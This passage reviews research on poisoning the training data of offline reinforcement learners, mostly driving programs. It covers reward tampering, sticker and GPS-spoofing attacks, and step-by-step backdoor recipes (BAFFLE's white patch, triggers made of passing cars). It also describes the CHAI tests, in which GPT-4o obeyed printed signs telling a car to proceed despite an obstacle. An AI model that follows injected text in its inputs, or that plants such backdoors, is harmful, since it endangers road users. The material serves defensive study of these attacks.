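Q is the value the learner would calculate from the false rewards, and m is a safety margin. The attacker has the whole dataset and knows how the learner works. If the learner uses a table, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the attack that changes the rewards least.

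An attacker who can write in any reward can impose any policy on such a learner. One way is to give every target action a reward of (1 − γ)m and every other action a reward of −γm, which makes each target action worth m and every other action worth 0. Smaller changes to the rewards usually achieve the same result.

How much an attacker must change depends on Δ, which is the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative in the clean data, plus the margin. Measured by the total of all changes, the smallest successful attack is at least ½(1 − γ)Δ times the number of records of the rarest combination, and at most ½(1 + γ)Δ times the number of records in the whole file. The range is wide because some targets require changes to common actions and others only to rare ones. For example, raising B's average to match A's takes a total change of 40 × 0.1 = 4, while lowering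 A's average to match B's takes 4,000 × 0.1 = 400.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle with 400 records. The policy learned from clean data drove the vehicle to one point, and the attacker wanted it to stop one unit from that point. The attack succeeded by changing each reward by about 0.04 on average, when a typical reward had a magnitude of about 5.6. In a small grid world, where the attack aimed to change the route, the changes were about 12 percent of the size of the original rewards. The grid world had only one record for each combination of state and action, and the learner was not pessimistic, so a large hospital dataset could be much harder to attack.

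### When false rewards are not enough

An attacker who can set rewards to any value can impose any policy by changing rewards alone. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that some policies cannot be imposed this way if rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 gives offline learners little protection. Rangi and colleagues study online learners, and their attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. If the attacker also changed rewards for following that policy, it would have to keep falsifying them for as long as the learner followed it. An offline attacker falsifies the dataset only once, so it could write 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. The target policy would then look best, though the attacker might have to change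 most of the dataset.

Shared features can protect a learner from false rewards. Suppose a learner assumes that a drug's benefit rises or falls in a straight line with the dose. Under that assumption, the best dose is always the highest or the lowest, so no set of false rewards can make the learner strictly prefer the middle one. The same assumption also prevents it from recommending the middle dose when that dose really is best.

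*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for linear problems. The test looks for false rewards that leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged but make each target action better than the alternatives by the largest possible gap. If that gap is positive, an attack can succeed with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, any successful attack requires tampering at least proportional to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

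Experiments applied the test to linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases where the test predicted that little corruption would be enough, and failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases where it predicted resistance. Different approximations of the same task could differ in whether they resisted attack, so resistance depends partly on how the learner represents the task.

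These results do not contradict the pigeonhole argument. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also study online learners, and they call a problem robust if the amount of tampering an attack requires must grow in proportion to the amount of experience. An adversary who falsifies a fixed 0.05 percent of a dataset also tampers in proportion to its size. A problem can therefore be robust by their definition and still be vulnerable to a small share of false records. The middle dose is safer because no amount of tampering can make the learner prefer it.

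### Learning well from wrong rewards

Offline learners sometimes do well even when every reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 of them on simulated robot tasks, using several algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards' negatives. On a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, one algorithm often did much better with these false rewards than the policy that had produced the data. In some cases it even did better than when it was trained on the true rewards.

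Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that lead to situations outside the dataset. In the hopping data, recording stopped when the robot fell, so the long recordings were the ones in which it stayed upright. A policy that kept to familiar situations for as long as possible therefore also kept the robot upright. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can find a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data favour good behaviour in this way.

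The example of the two treatments also shows that wrong rewards throughout the file can do less harm than a few that all favour one rare action. If somebody erases every outcome, so that both survival rates become zero, the learner with the 1/√n penalty still chooses A, because A has the smaller penalty. Random outcomes would almost certainly lead to the same choice. Reversing the sign of every reward gives A a score of −0.616 and B a score of −0.658, so the learner still chooses A, the right treatment. But ten well-chosen false survivals make it choose B.

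The effect also has limits. On a running task in which every recording lasted 1,000 steps, learners with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Conservative Q-learning, the method in the steroid study, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking task. Learners also depended more on correct rewards when the data came from many different policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. Such varied data does, however, make it harder for a few false records to control an estimate.

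Staying close to the recorded data probably protects a policy more in driving than in intensive care. A policy that stays close to the logs of competent drivers will usually drive acceptably. In the AI Clinician's data, 22.5 percent of the patients died. A treatment policy can stay within such records and still follow a course that ended in death, so correctly recorded outcomes are needed to distinguish good courses of treatment from bad ones.

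## How altered traffic signs and hacked navigation instructions can enter driving data

Research on corrupted data in reinforcement learning often uses altered traffic signs and hacked navigation as examples from driving. Either can mislead a car on the road without corrupting the records from which later cars learn. Corrupting those records requires several further errors, which a driver who reacts correctly or a person who labels the sign correctly can often prevent.

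### Where the examples come from

Ye and colleagues name hacked navigation instructions and contaminated traffic signs as threats to real systems, citing *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). That study tested stickers on road signs and did not cover navigation. The stickers caused an already trained program to misclassify the signs, so by Ye and colleagues' own distinction this was a test-time attack, not the training-data corruption they set out to study.

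The sticker example made more sense in earlier work on online learners, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it to introduce *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. A program that learns while it drives adjusts its policy to whatever it observes, so a misread sign becomes training data at once. An offline learner encounters the misreading only if somebody records it. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) added hacked navigation systems, and Ye and colleagues applied both examples to offline data the next year. Ye, He and colleagues (2024) used stronger wording in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, writing that self-driving cars "frequently fall victim" to hacked maps and altered signs. They also cite only the sticker study, which reports an experiment and no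 incidents on the road.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to recognise road signs, and had full access to both. They used a computer to search for a pattern that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer for many pictures of the same sign, taken from different distances and angles. They confined the pattern to patches that looked like graffiti, so that people would ignore it.

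The first classifier misclassified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 pictures taken from fixed positions. It did the same in 84.8 percent of the frames examined from video taken in a car approaching at up to 20 mph. It classified every unaltered sign correctly. The second classifier misclassified its stickered sign as a speed limit of 80 from 80 percent of the fixed positions and in 87.5 percent of the video frames.

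No car acted on these readings, and the researchers had cropped each picture by hand around the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the first classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen about 70 percent of the time and some wrong answer 90 percent of the time. A real car must also find the sign in the whole scene, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that these stickers did not fool the usual detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied only classifiers, and that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector.

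Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four commercially sold cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a car, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. Since they could not see the cars' software, they designed stickers against two public detectors and tested whether the same stickers worked on the cars. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and repeated each test three times.

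The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. The other two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and one of them used Eykholt and colleagues' method. That car still recognised all the altered speed limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the original studies had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks on unfamiliar programs.

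One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car has to keep it hidden throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If a car took 20 independent looks at a sign, a sticker that hid the sign in 90 percent of looks would keep it hidden for the whole approach only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). A fake sign that worked in only 10 percent of looks would enter the car's memory 88 percent of the time. Real looks are not independent, but Wang and colleagues found a similar effect. When they took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50 to 90 percent by the older measures to 6.6 percent or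 less.

### From a sticker to a false record

For a sticker on a stop sign to corrupt an offline dataset, all of the following must happen:

1. A car that is collecting data passes the sign, and the developer keeps that part of the log.
2. The developer converts the camera images into a list of objects, such as "stop sign, 30 m ahead". A policy that learns directly from images skips this step, and its images are accurate, because the sign really did have stickers on it.
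3. The software that lists the objects misreads the sign.
4. Nobody corrects the mistake. A person labelling the image would see a stop sign with graffiti, and a map that lists road signs would contradict the software.
5. The developer stores the wrong reading as part of the state, or uses it to calculate the reward.

The test of whether a record is false or an event was manipulated gives a different answer for each part of the log. Suppose a human driver sees the sign and stops:

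| Entry | Content | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | A stop sign with stickers | No |
| Label from an honest person | Stop sign | No |
| Reading by the deceived software | Speed limit 45 | Yes, if the entry is supposed to describe the sign |
| Action | The driver brakes and stops | No |
| Reward based on events | No collision, a few seconds lost | No |
| Reward based on the software's reading | Penalty for stopping without a reason | Yes |

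Even if all five steps happen, the program probably won't learn to ignore stop signs, because no record shows anyone driving past a sign logged as "stop". The log pairs "speed limit 45" with stopping, so a program that copies the driver might learn to brake at speed limit signs, which could cause a rear-end collision. If the state also describes the shape of the junction, these records might even teach the program to stop there when its software misreads the sign.

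Stickers that made the software read speed limit signs as stop signs would be more dangerous than stickers that did the reverse. Human drivers would correctly carry on, and the log would show many of them passing "stop signs" at 45 mph without harm. A program that copied them could learn to ignore stop signs. So could an offline reinforcement learner if its reward counted only collisions and progress. If the reward also included a penalty for passing a stop sign, the developer's program would apply it to these records, which would discourage that behaviour.

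The driver's correct action helps only if a person is driving. A self-driving car that misreads the sign because of the sticker may drive through the junction, usually without incident. The log then pairs "speed limit 45" with driving on. That is the right action at a real 45 mph sign, so the record does little damage, but it also doesn't help the learner correct the mistake.

A single altered sign also produces few false records. Eykholt and colleagues began filming about 250 feet from the sign, and a car travelling at 20 mph covers that distance in 8.5 seconds, or 17 half-second transitions. If 20 data-collecting cars passed the sign and the software misread it 84.8 percent of the time, about 288 records would be false, or 0.03 percent of a file of one million. As with the rarely used treatment B, such a small share can matter when the false records describe a rare situation. Stop signs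 are common in American driving data, so a few altered ones are unlikely to change how a policy treats stop signs in general, although they might affect its behaviour at one unusual junction.

The number of false entries in a driving log depends on whether it records the software's reading of a sign in each frame or the value held in the car's memory. In a log of frame-by-frame readings, every misreading is a false entry, even when the car has the correct value in memory and drives properly. If the log records the value in memory instead, one correct reading can keep the entries accurate for the rest of the approach to the sign, but one fake sign that the software reads as real can make them false.

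Stickers could do more damage if the developer used the software's readings as labels to train its next version. The new version could learn that a stop sign with these stickers means "speed limit 45". This would resemble the backdoors that researchers have planted in driving policies. An honest labeller would prevent this too. The effect of a sticker on the camera, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), is harder to correct because the sticker alters the stored images, and a labeller can fix only the labels.

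### Honest labels that teach a false cue

An attacker can also mislead a learner with images and labels that are all correct. In *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), the attacker controls electronic billboards beside traffic lights. While cars collect training data, each billboard shows a different picture for each colour of the light. The learner may come to rely on the pictures as well as the lights. Once the trained cars are in use, the attacker changes which picture goes with which colour.

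The researchers tested this in CARLA, the driving simulator that Sisask and colleagues also used. They first trained a classifier to recognise the colour of traffic lights in a town with 24 lights, where it was 99.57 percent accurate. In a second town with 37 lights, its accuracy was only 65.51 percent, which gave the developer a reason to retrain it there. Retraining on clean data raised its accuracy to 98.25 percent, even with billboards in the test images, so the billboards alone did no harm.

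In the poisoned training data, a dog appeared with green, a cat with red and a fish with yellow. In the test, the cat appeared with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow. The accuracy depended on how many lights had billboards during training:

| Lights with billboards in training | Accuracy with billboards at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards also at other lights |
|---|---|---|
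| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | Not applicable |

With nine billboards, the retrained classifier was slightly less accurate at those lights than the original had been in the second town. With all 37, it was about as accurate as random guessing among three colours. It probably still used the lights to some extent, because each picture now appeared with a different colour and a classifier that looked only at the billboards would have been wrong every time.

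Moving the billboards by a few metres or using other pictures made little difference. Retraining only part of the network reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With 18 billboards, accuracy at the affected lights was 73.7 percent when the researchers retrained about a fifth of the network's parameters, and 62.4 percent when they retrained all of them.

The safeguards that work against stickers fail here because the images show what was really there and the labels are correct. The logged actions would be correct too, since a human driver would stop at red and go at green. An auditor who compared each image with its label would find nothing wrong. The problem is that the dataset contains no scene in which the billboard and the light disagree, so at lights with billboards the data doesn't show which of the two matters. Lights without billboards do show this, but even when they made up 34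 of the 37, they did not fully protect the classifier.

Patel and colleagues tested their attack in simulation, on a classifier rather than a reinforcement learner. The attack could plausibly also work on an offline reinforcement learner that uses images, because a billboard picture that always appears with a red light predicts the penalty for driving on as well as the light does. But their experiment does not show how much such a learner would rely on the picture. The attack also requires billboards that change in time with the lights, and the attacker must still control billboards when the trained cars are in use.

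### False positions

Stickers on a stop sign rarely deceive human drivers, but many drivers follow navigation instructions without question. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who broadcasts false satellite signals so that a navigation app miscalculates the car's position. A random false position would soon produce an impossible instruction, such as a left turn where there is no road. The attacker therefore chooses a false position from which the route on the map has the same shape as real roads near the car. When the app tells the driver to turn right, there is a right turn ahead, but it leads somewhere else.

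The researchers tested 40 people in a driving simulator in the United States and China, without telling them the purpose beforehand. Thirty-eight of them followed the instructions to every wrong destination. In calculations based on 600 real taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, the method found an average of 1,547 possible false routes per trip. The researchers also tried the attack on their own car on real roads.

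If such a car were collecting data, its log would pair real turns with positions on other streets, in both the state and the next state. Checking the positions against the logged speeds and turns might not reveal the error, because the false route has the same shape as the real one. Comparing the positions with the camera images could reveal it, since the images would show a different street. If the developer worked out the positions from the images instead, the records would be true, but they would still overrepresent the roads to which the attacker had sent people, as with the hacked navigation system that sent 300 extra drivers left.

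Recording the wrong street matters little for a policy that decides how closely to follow a lorry, but it matters more if the developer uses the position to look up the speed limit. A driver doing 30 km/h in a residential street could then appear to be driving slowly on a 50 km/h road, and a reward for keeping up with traffic would penalise careful driving.

Self-driving cars are harder to mislead because they usually combine satellite positions with motion sensors and laser scans of their surroundings. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system, on six recordings of real drives. In their first analysis, 71 percent of even the most effective false signals moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm. An attacker would need to shift it by more than 90 cm to send the car off the road and 2.4 m to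 put it in the oncoming lane.

However, the software's position estimate was sometimes uncertain, and a false satellite signal could then dominate the estimate. The error grew exponentially, and the software began to reject data from its accurate sensors. Attacks that exploited these moments and could last two minutes reached the off-road distance in at least 97 percent of attempts on every recording, and the oncoming-lane distance in at least 91.3 percent. These figures assume the best settings for each recording. When the researchers had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent.

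An attack that falsifies a car's recorded position affects the log differently depending on who is driving. A human driver stays in the correct lane while the log shows the car in the oncoming one. The steering is recorded correctly but the state is false, so a penalty for driving on the wrong side would punish good driving. A self-driving car would steer to correct an error that does not exist, and might hit the kerb while the log shows it in the middle of its lane. The log would then contain a real collision with a false position, so the learning algorithm would attribute the crash to something the car did while apparently well placed.

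False satellite signals are a problem outside experiments, at least at sea. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 incidents affecting 1,311 civilian ships in Russia since 2016. This is better evidence for the navigation example than the sticker study, but it does not involve cars or show that anyone's training data was corrupted.

### False maps, traffic reports and vehicle messages

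Cars also receive information from other cars and from shared maps. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a survey of attacks by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), describes two ways to falsify it. An attacker can report many fake drivers on the same road, so that the map service shows a traffic jam. An attacker can also intercept a real car's report and alter it before it reaches the service, which then passes the false information to other cars.

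As with the false report of a closed road, if the map service reported a traffic jam that didn't exist, the entry "traffic jam ahead" would be false, but "the map service reported a traffic jam" would be true. A learner trained on the second kind of entry could discover that the service's reports are unreliable, if the log also shows how fast traffic was moving.

A false map can do more damage than a sticker because many cars use the same map. If somebody changes a speed limit on it from 50 to 80 km/h, every data-collecting car on that road may store the wrong limit. Any reward that depends on the limit will also be wrong, and ordinary driving will look too slow. The developer can also no longer use the map to catch software that misreads a sign. A person labelling the images could still notice the mistake if a speed limit sign was visible.

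When a vehicle receives a false message from another vehicle, the driver's correct response can make the recorded data harmful. Suppose cars warn those behind them when they brake hard, and a dataset contains 100 real warnings, after all of which the drivers braked. An attacker adds 300 false warnings, and the drivers who receive them see that the road ahead is clear and carry on. If the log records every warning as "car ahead braking", it now shows drivers braking in only 25 percent of such cases, and no harm coming to those who did not. The log misstates what the drivers were responding to, just as it would if software read a speed limit sign as a stop sign. If the state also includes the measured distance to the car ahead, the learner can use it to tell the false warnings from the real ones.

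### Printed text that a program obeys

Some experimental driving programs use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. These models can read a sign and treat its text as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to exploit this and tested them on DriveLM, a driving program that prompts a model with a series of questions about the scene and then asks what the car should do. The attacker knew the general task and the developer's instructions to the model, but not how the model worked internally.

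When DriveLM used OpenAI's GPT-4o, it chose the attacker's action in 81.8 percent of tests on the images the researchers had used to design the signs and 81.9 percent of tests on new images. Without a sign, the rate on new images was 2.1 percent. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, adding a sign raised the rate on new images from 33.1 to 51.3 percent, an increase of only about 18 percentage points.

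The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way. The right command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to drive on.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot ahead | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one test, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

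This attack happens while the program is operating, and a log of it would normally be accurate. The sign was there, the car drove on, and any collision did happen. If a collision carried a reward of −10, an offline learner would learn from the log not to obey such signs. A human driver would probably ignore the sign, and the log would show that too.

A false record could arise if a developer used a vision-language model to label the logs. Burbano and colleagues tested a similar attack on CloudTrack, a program that helps drones find a particular vehicle. They placed text on an image of a civilian car so that GPT-4o would misclassify it as a police car, and this kind of attack worked 91 percent of the time on new images. A mistake like this in the labels would put a false object in the state. If the developer also used the model to score the driving, a sign reading "proceed" might cause it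 to give a low reward to a driver who had correctly stopped.

### People who supply and label the data

Someone who can edit the dataset doesn't need to deceive a car. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on cars' vision systems, distinguishes attacks on a system's data, its trained model and its live input. A sticker on a sign is an attack on the live input, while a dishonest data supplier or annotator (a person who labels the data) can attack the data directly. Developers rarely publish who can edit which files, but each person's job gives some idea of what they would need to be able to change.

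| Person | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who labels objects in images | Yes | No | Only if the developer calculates it from the labels |
| Reviewer who judges which of two drives is better | No | No | Yes |
| Supplier who delivers complete logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the logs include it or the data used to calculate it |
| Engineer who converts logs into transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

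Steering and braking data come from the car's own instruments, so someone who labels objects doesn't need to edit them. But the annotator can still change what each action appears to respond to. Suppose 100 records show a lorry slowing down ahead. The driver brakes in 90 of them and safely carries on in the other 10 because the lorry is turning off the road. If a dishonest annotator leaves the lorry out of 81 of the records in which the driver brakes, the dataset has only 19 records with a slowing lorry, and the driver brakes in nine of them. A program that copies the drivers would then brake 47 percent of the time when a lorry slows ahead, instead of 90 percent.

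The same false labels can mislead a pessimistic learner, even though the annotator changes no actions or rewards. Suppose the learner subtracts 1/√n from the value of each action, as in the example of treatments A and B, and that braking and carrying on have the same estimated value. With correct labels, the penalty is 0.11 for braking and 0.32 for carrying on, so the learner brakes. With the false labels, the penalty for braking rises to 0.33, so the learner carries on.

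Patel and colleagues expect a human audit to find wrong labels easily, which is true if the auditor checks the right records. In a file of 10,000 records, a random check of 100 would have about a 56 percent chance of including at least one of the 81 false labels, and the auditor might take a single missing lorry for an ordinary mistake. Checking every record in which a driver braked on an apparently empty road would find all 81, as long as the developer still had the original images.

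A supplier who delivers complete logs could be harder to catch. The supplier could leave out whole drives, or alter the images, positions and actions so that they still agree with one another. A developer with no cars of its own on those roads would have no independent record to compare the logs with.

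## Experiments that poisoned the training data of driving programs

Researchers who run poisoning experiments on driving programs give the attacker about as much access as a supplier who can alter images, positions and actions together. In most of these experiments, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that occurs only when a chosen trigger appears. A program with a backdoor drives normally in the developer's tests, so the developer has little reason to suspect the training data. All the experiments took place in simulators. The attackers who planted backdoors altered at least 10 percent of the records, far more than the five in 10,000 that were enough to promote treatment B.

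### A white patch in the camera image

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, poisoned a public dataset of 100,000 records from the CARLA simulator. The task is to keep a car in its lane without hitting other vehicles, using camera images of only 48 by 48 pixels. The attacker could rewrite records but had no access to the simulator and did not know which learning method the developer would use. The attack had four steps:

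1. Train a deliberately bad driver on the same dataset, by having an offline learner seek the lowest total reward instead of the highest.
2. Pick 10 percent of the records at random, and replace the action in each with what the bad driver would do there.
3. Paste a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the top-left corner of each of those images.
4. Replace the reward with one higher than three-quarters of the rewards in the dataset.

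The attacker needs the bad driver because the dataset comes from reasonably competent driving and contains few very bad actions to copy. Pessimism doesn't stop the attack, because the false records make the bad actions look well supported by the data and no genuine record contains an image with the patch.

Gong and colleagues used nine learning algorithms to train driving programs on the poisoned data. Without the patch, the poisoning lowered the programs' driving scores by an average of 0.7 percent. When the patch appeared for 20 steps in a row, on trips of about 200 steps, the scores fell by an average of 47.4 percent. The patch had little effect on programs trained on clean data. When it appeared for one step in every 20, their scores fell by 1.3 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for programs trained on poisoned data.

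The average of 47.4 percent is a poor guide to how well the attack works on a competent driver. The scale runs from −143 for the worst policy to 440 for the best one trained on clean data, and five of the nine learners scored below 50 even without the patch. The other four lost about a third on average:

| Learner | Score without the patch | Score with the patch for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 400 | 207 |
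| Conservative Q-learning | 419 | 216 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 221 | 23 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 420 | 379 |

Implicit Q-learning hardly reacted to the patch, although it lost between 59 and 80 percent on three simulated robots that the researchers also tested.

The researchers then tried to detect the poisoned records with standard software, which mostly failed. On the driving task, the results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. One method, which looks for unusual clusters in the activity inside the trained network, found every poisoned record without a false alarm when the network was trained with conservative Q-learning, but found none with batch-constrained Q-learning. Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor, raising scores when the patch was present by 1.2 percent.

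This trigger would be hard to produce on a road. The patch in the experiment stayed in one corner of the image. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put up a small sign, but a sign would grow and move across the image as the car approached. To reproduce the patch exactly, the attacker would have to alter the camera's output or stick something on the lens.

### A backdoor triggered by other cars

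Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, avoided this difficulty by using the movement of other cars as the trigger. In the main version, two cars overtake the target car at the same time, one on each side, and the target then swerves left. The attacker's cars don't have to touch the target or drive aggressively, so their drivers might appear blameless.

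The attacker can rewrite the training data but doesn't know the learning method. Later, the attacker also controls the cars that set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues describe this person as a dishonest annotator, though changing actions and rewards would normally require a supplier's or engineer's access.

The experiments used MetaDrive, a simulator that gives the driving program a list of numbers instead of images. The numbers describe the car's own speed and heading, the direction of the next point on its route, and the distances to objects within 50 metres. The program controls the steering and the throttle. It earns reward mainly for progress along the road, and loses 5 points for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road.

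To poison the data, the attacker needs many examples of two cars passing in a coordinated way. Plotting these by hand would take too long, so the researchers generated them automatically. They put the target car in the middle of three lanes and an attacking car in the lane on each side. Simple rules drove the attacking cars, for example by keeping them in lane at a safe distance or making them overtake when there was a gap. The researchers then wrote the desired manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when:

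F[t₁, t₂] (car 1 is in square R₁) and F[t₃, t₄] (car 2 is in square R₂)

F means "at some moment in this interval". For a simultaneous pass, R₁ and R₂ are small squares ahead of the target car, one on each side, and the two intervals match. Software scores each simulated run against the formula. A positive score means the cars satisfied the formula, and a negative score measures how far they were from satisfying it. If a run fails, the program randomly changes the starting positions and speeds and tries again. With 51 possible positions and 31 speeds for each car, there are about 2.5 million combinations for two cars.

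For each successful run, the researchers recorded what the target car's sensors would have read, replaced the car's action with a sudden left turn, and replaced the reward with half of the largest final reward. Swerving left after two cars pass then looks to an offline learner like one of the best things a driver can do.

### Near misses that keep the backdoor hidden

When the researchers added only these poisoned runs, the backdoor was much too sensitive. The program swerved for one passing car as well as for two, because the sensor readings are similar. A developer would soon notice this in testing.

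The researchers therefore added runs that resembled the trigger but scored −15 or lower against the formula, and left the correct driving actions in place. They used as many of these near misses as poisoned runs, so at a poisoning rate of 10 percent the attacker supplies roughly a fifth of the data. The near misses are true records of staged events, so an auditor who compared them with what happened in the simulator would find nothing wrong.

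On the easy map, a program trained without near misses failed every trip on which other cars almost performed the simultaneous pass, while one trained with near misses failed none. On the two harder maps, including near misses in the training data lowered the failure rate on these trips from 78–100 percent to 9–13 percent, no worse than on ordinary trips.

The attacker has to choose the near misses carefully. When the researchers allowed near misses that scored as high as −10, which were more like the trigger, the simultaneous pass caused failures on 91 percent of trips on the easy map instead of 100 percent. Some of them were probably too similar to the trigger for the program to reliably distinguish the two.

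The researchers also failed to make the backdoor respond only to cars passing at 60 mph. It responded to speeds from 25 to 80 mph, even after they added examples that resembled the trigger but had different speeds. The backdoor may be responding to the arrangement of the cars rather than their movement, because the sensor readings describe a single moment and show position better than movement.

### What happened with and without the trigger

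Chen and colleagues tested three triggers: the simultaneous pass, one car passing while another overtakes, and one car braking suddenly ahead on the left while another overtakes. The main learner was COptiDICE, an offline method that discourages departures from the recorded data. When trained on clean data, it earned an average reward of 388 on the easy map, 319 on the medium map and 267 on the hard map. The car failed to reach its destination safely on 0, 23 and 18 percent of trips, respectively.

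The table shows the results with 10 percent poisoning and a sudden left turn as the planted action. Each figure is an average over 100 trips.

| Map | Trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger | Failed trips without trigger | Failed trips with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Simultaneous pass | 368 | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | Pass and overtake | 360 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | Brake and overtake | 385 | 131 | 0% | 90% |
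| Medium | Simultaneous pass | 310 | 43 | 15% | 100% |
| Medium | Pass and overtake | 300 | 38 | 21% | 89% |
| Medium | Brake and overtake | 303 | 69 | 34% | 73% |
| Hard | Simultaneous pass | 268 | 82 | 33% | 100% |
| Hard | Pass and overtake | 255 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| Hard | Brake and overtake | 246 | 76 | 21% | 56% |

On the easy map, a developer who tested the program without the trigger would see a slightly lower reward and no failures. When the trigger appeared and two cars passed together, every trip failed, and the reward of 8 means the car did not get far. The backdoor is easier to notice on the hard map, where the simultaneous-pass version failed 33 percent of ordinary trips, compared with 18 percent for the clean program. The easy map's figures are the most reliable, because some other tables in the paper swap the results for the medium and hard maps.

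More complicated triggers worked less reliably. Raising the poisoning rate to as much as 40 percent made failures more frequent when the trigger appeared, but also made ordinary driving worse. The researchers did not test any rate below 10 percent.

Sudden braking also worked as the planted action. On the easy map, every trip failed when the trigger was a simultaneous pass, and 81 to 85 percent failed with the other two triggers. A failure is not necessarily a crash, because a car that stops also doesn't reach its destination.

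### Differences between learners

The backdoor also affected four other learners, though less consistently. On the easy map, the trigger raised the failure rate of batch-constrained Q-learning from 0 to 69 percent of trips, and that of an imitation learner from 33 to 90 percent. On the hard map, the trigger did not raise the imitation learner's failure rate, which was 35 percent without it and 31 percent with it. This is weak evidence that imitation resists backdoors, because the imitation learner drove badly even on clean data.

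An imitation learner ignores rewards, so the false actions alone must have caused its failures on the easy map. This matters because a developer can recalculate rewards but usually has to trust the recorded actions. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, 2025) also describes highly effective backdoors in demonstration datasets that contain no rewards.

A version of imitation learning that trains only on trips with few recorded dangers did no better. Its failure rate on the easy map rose from 35 to 92 percent. The poisoned trips passed the filter because they were short and had few recorded dangers.

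The fifth learner, a constrained decision transformer, treats a drive as a sequence and predicts the next action in it. Chen and colleagues' attack raised its failure rate on the easy map from 15 to 73 percent. *TrojanTO*, a study of backdoors in such sequence models, reports that attacks relying on false rewards are largely ineffective against them. Chen and colleagues' attack may have worked better because it also falsified actions.

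### Smaller budgets and narrower access

Four other attacks suit an attacker who cannot alter the states, actions and rewards in a tenth of a dataset, because they use fewer records or change fewer parts of each one. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes coverage poisoning, which removes evidence about rare behaviour. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the policy contrast attack, which changes only rewards. The backdoor attack in *CS-GBA*, by Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), uses half of BAFFLE's poisoning budget. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, by He, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes SAPA, which changes only actions.

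| Attack | What it changes | How much | Trigger | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage poisoning | States and actions | 1% of records, mostly by up to 5% of their size | None | Driving in CARLA and three robots |
| CS-GBA | States, actions and rewards | 5% of records | One altered measurement | Three robots |
| Policy contrast | Rewards | As much in total as reversing the sign of 30% of rewards | None | Simulated robots |
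| SAPA | Actions | Not stated | None | Three robots |

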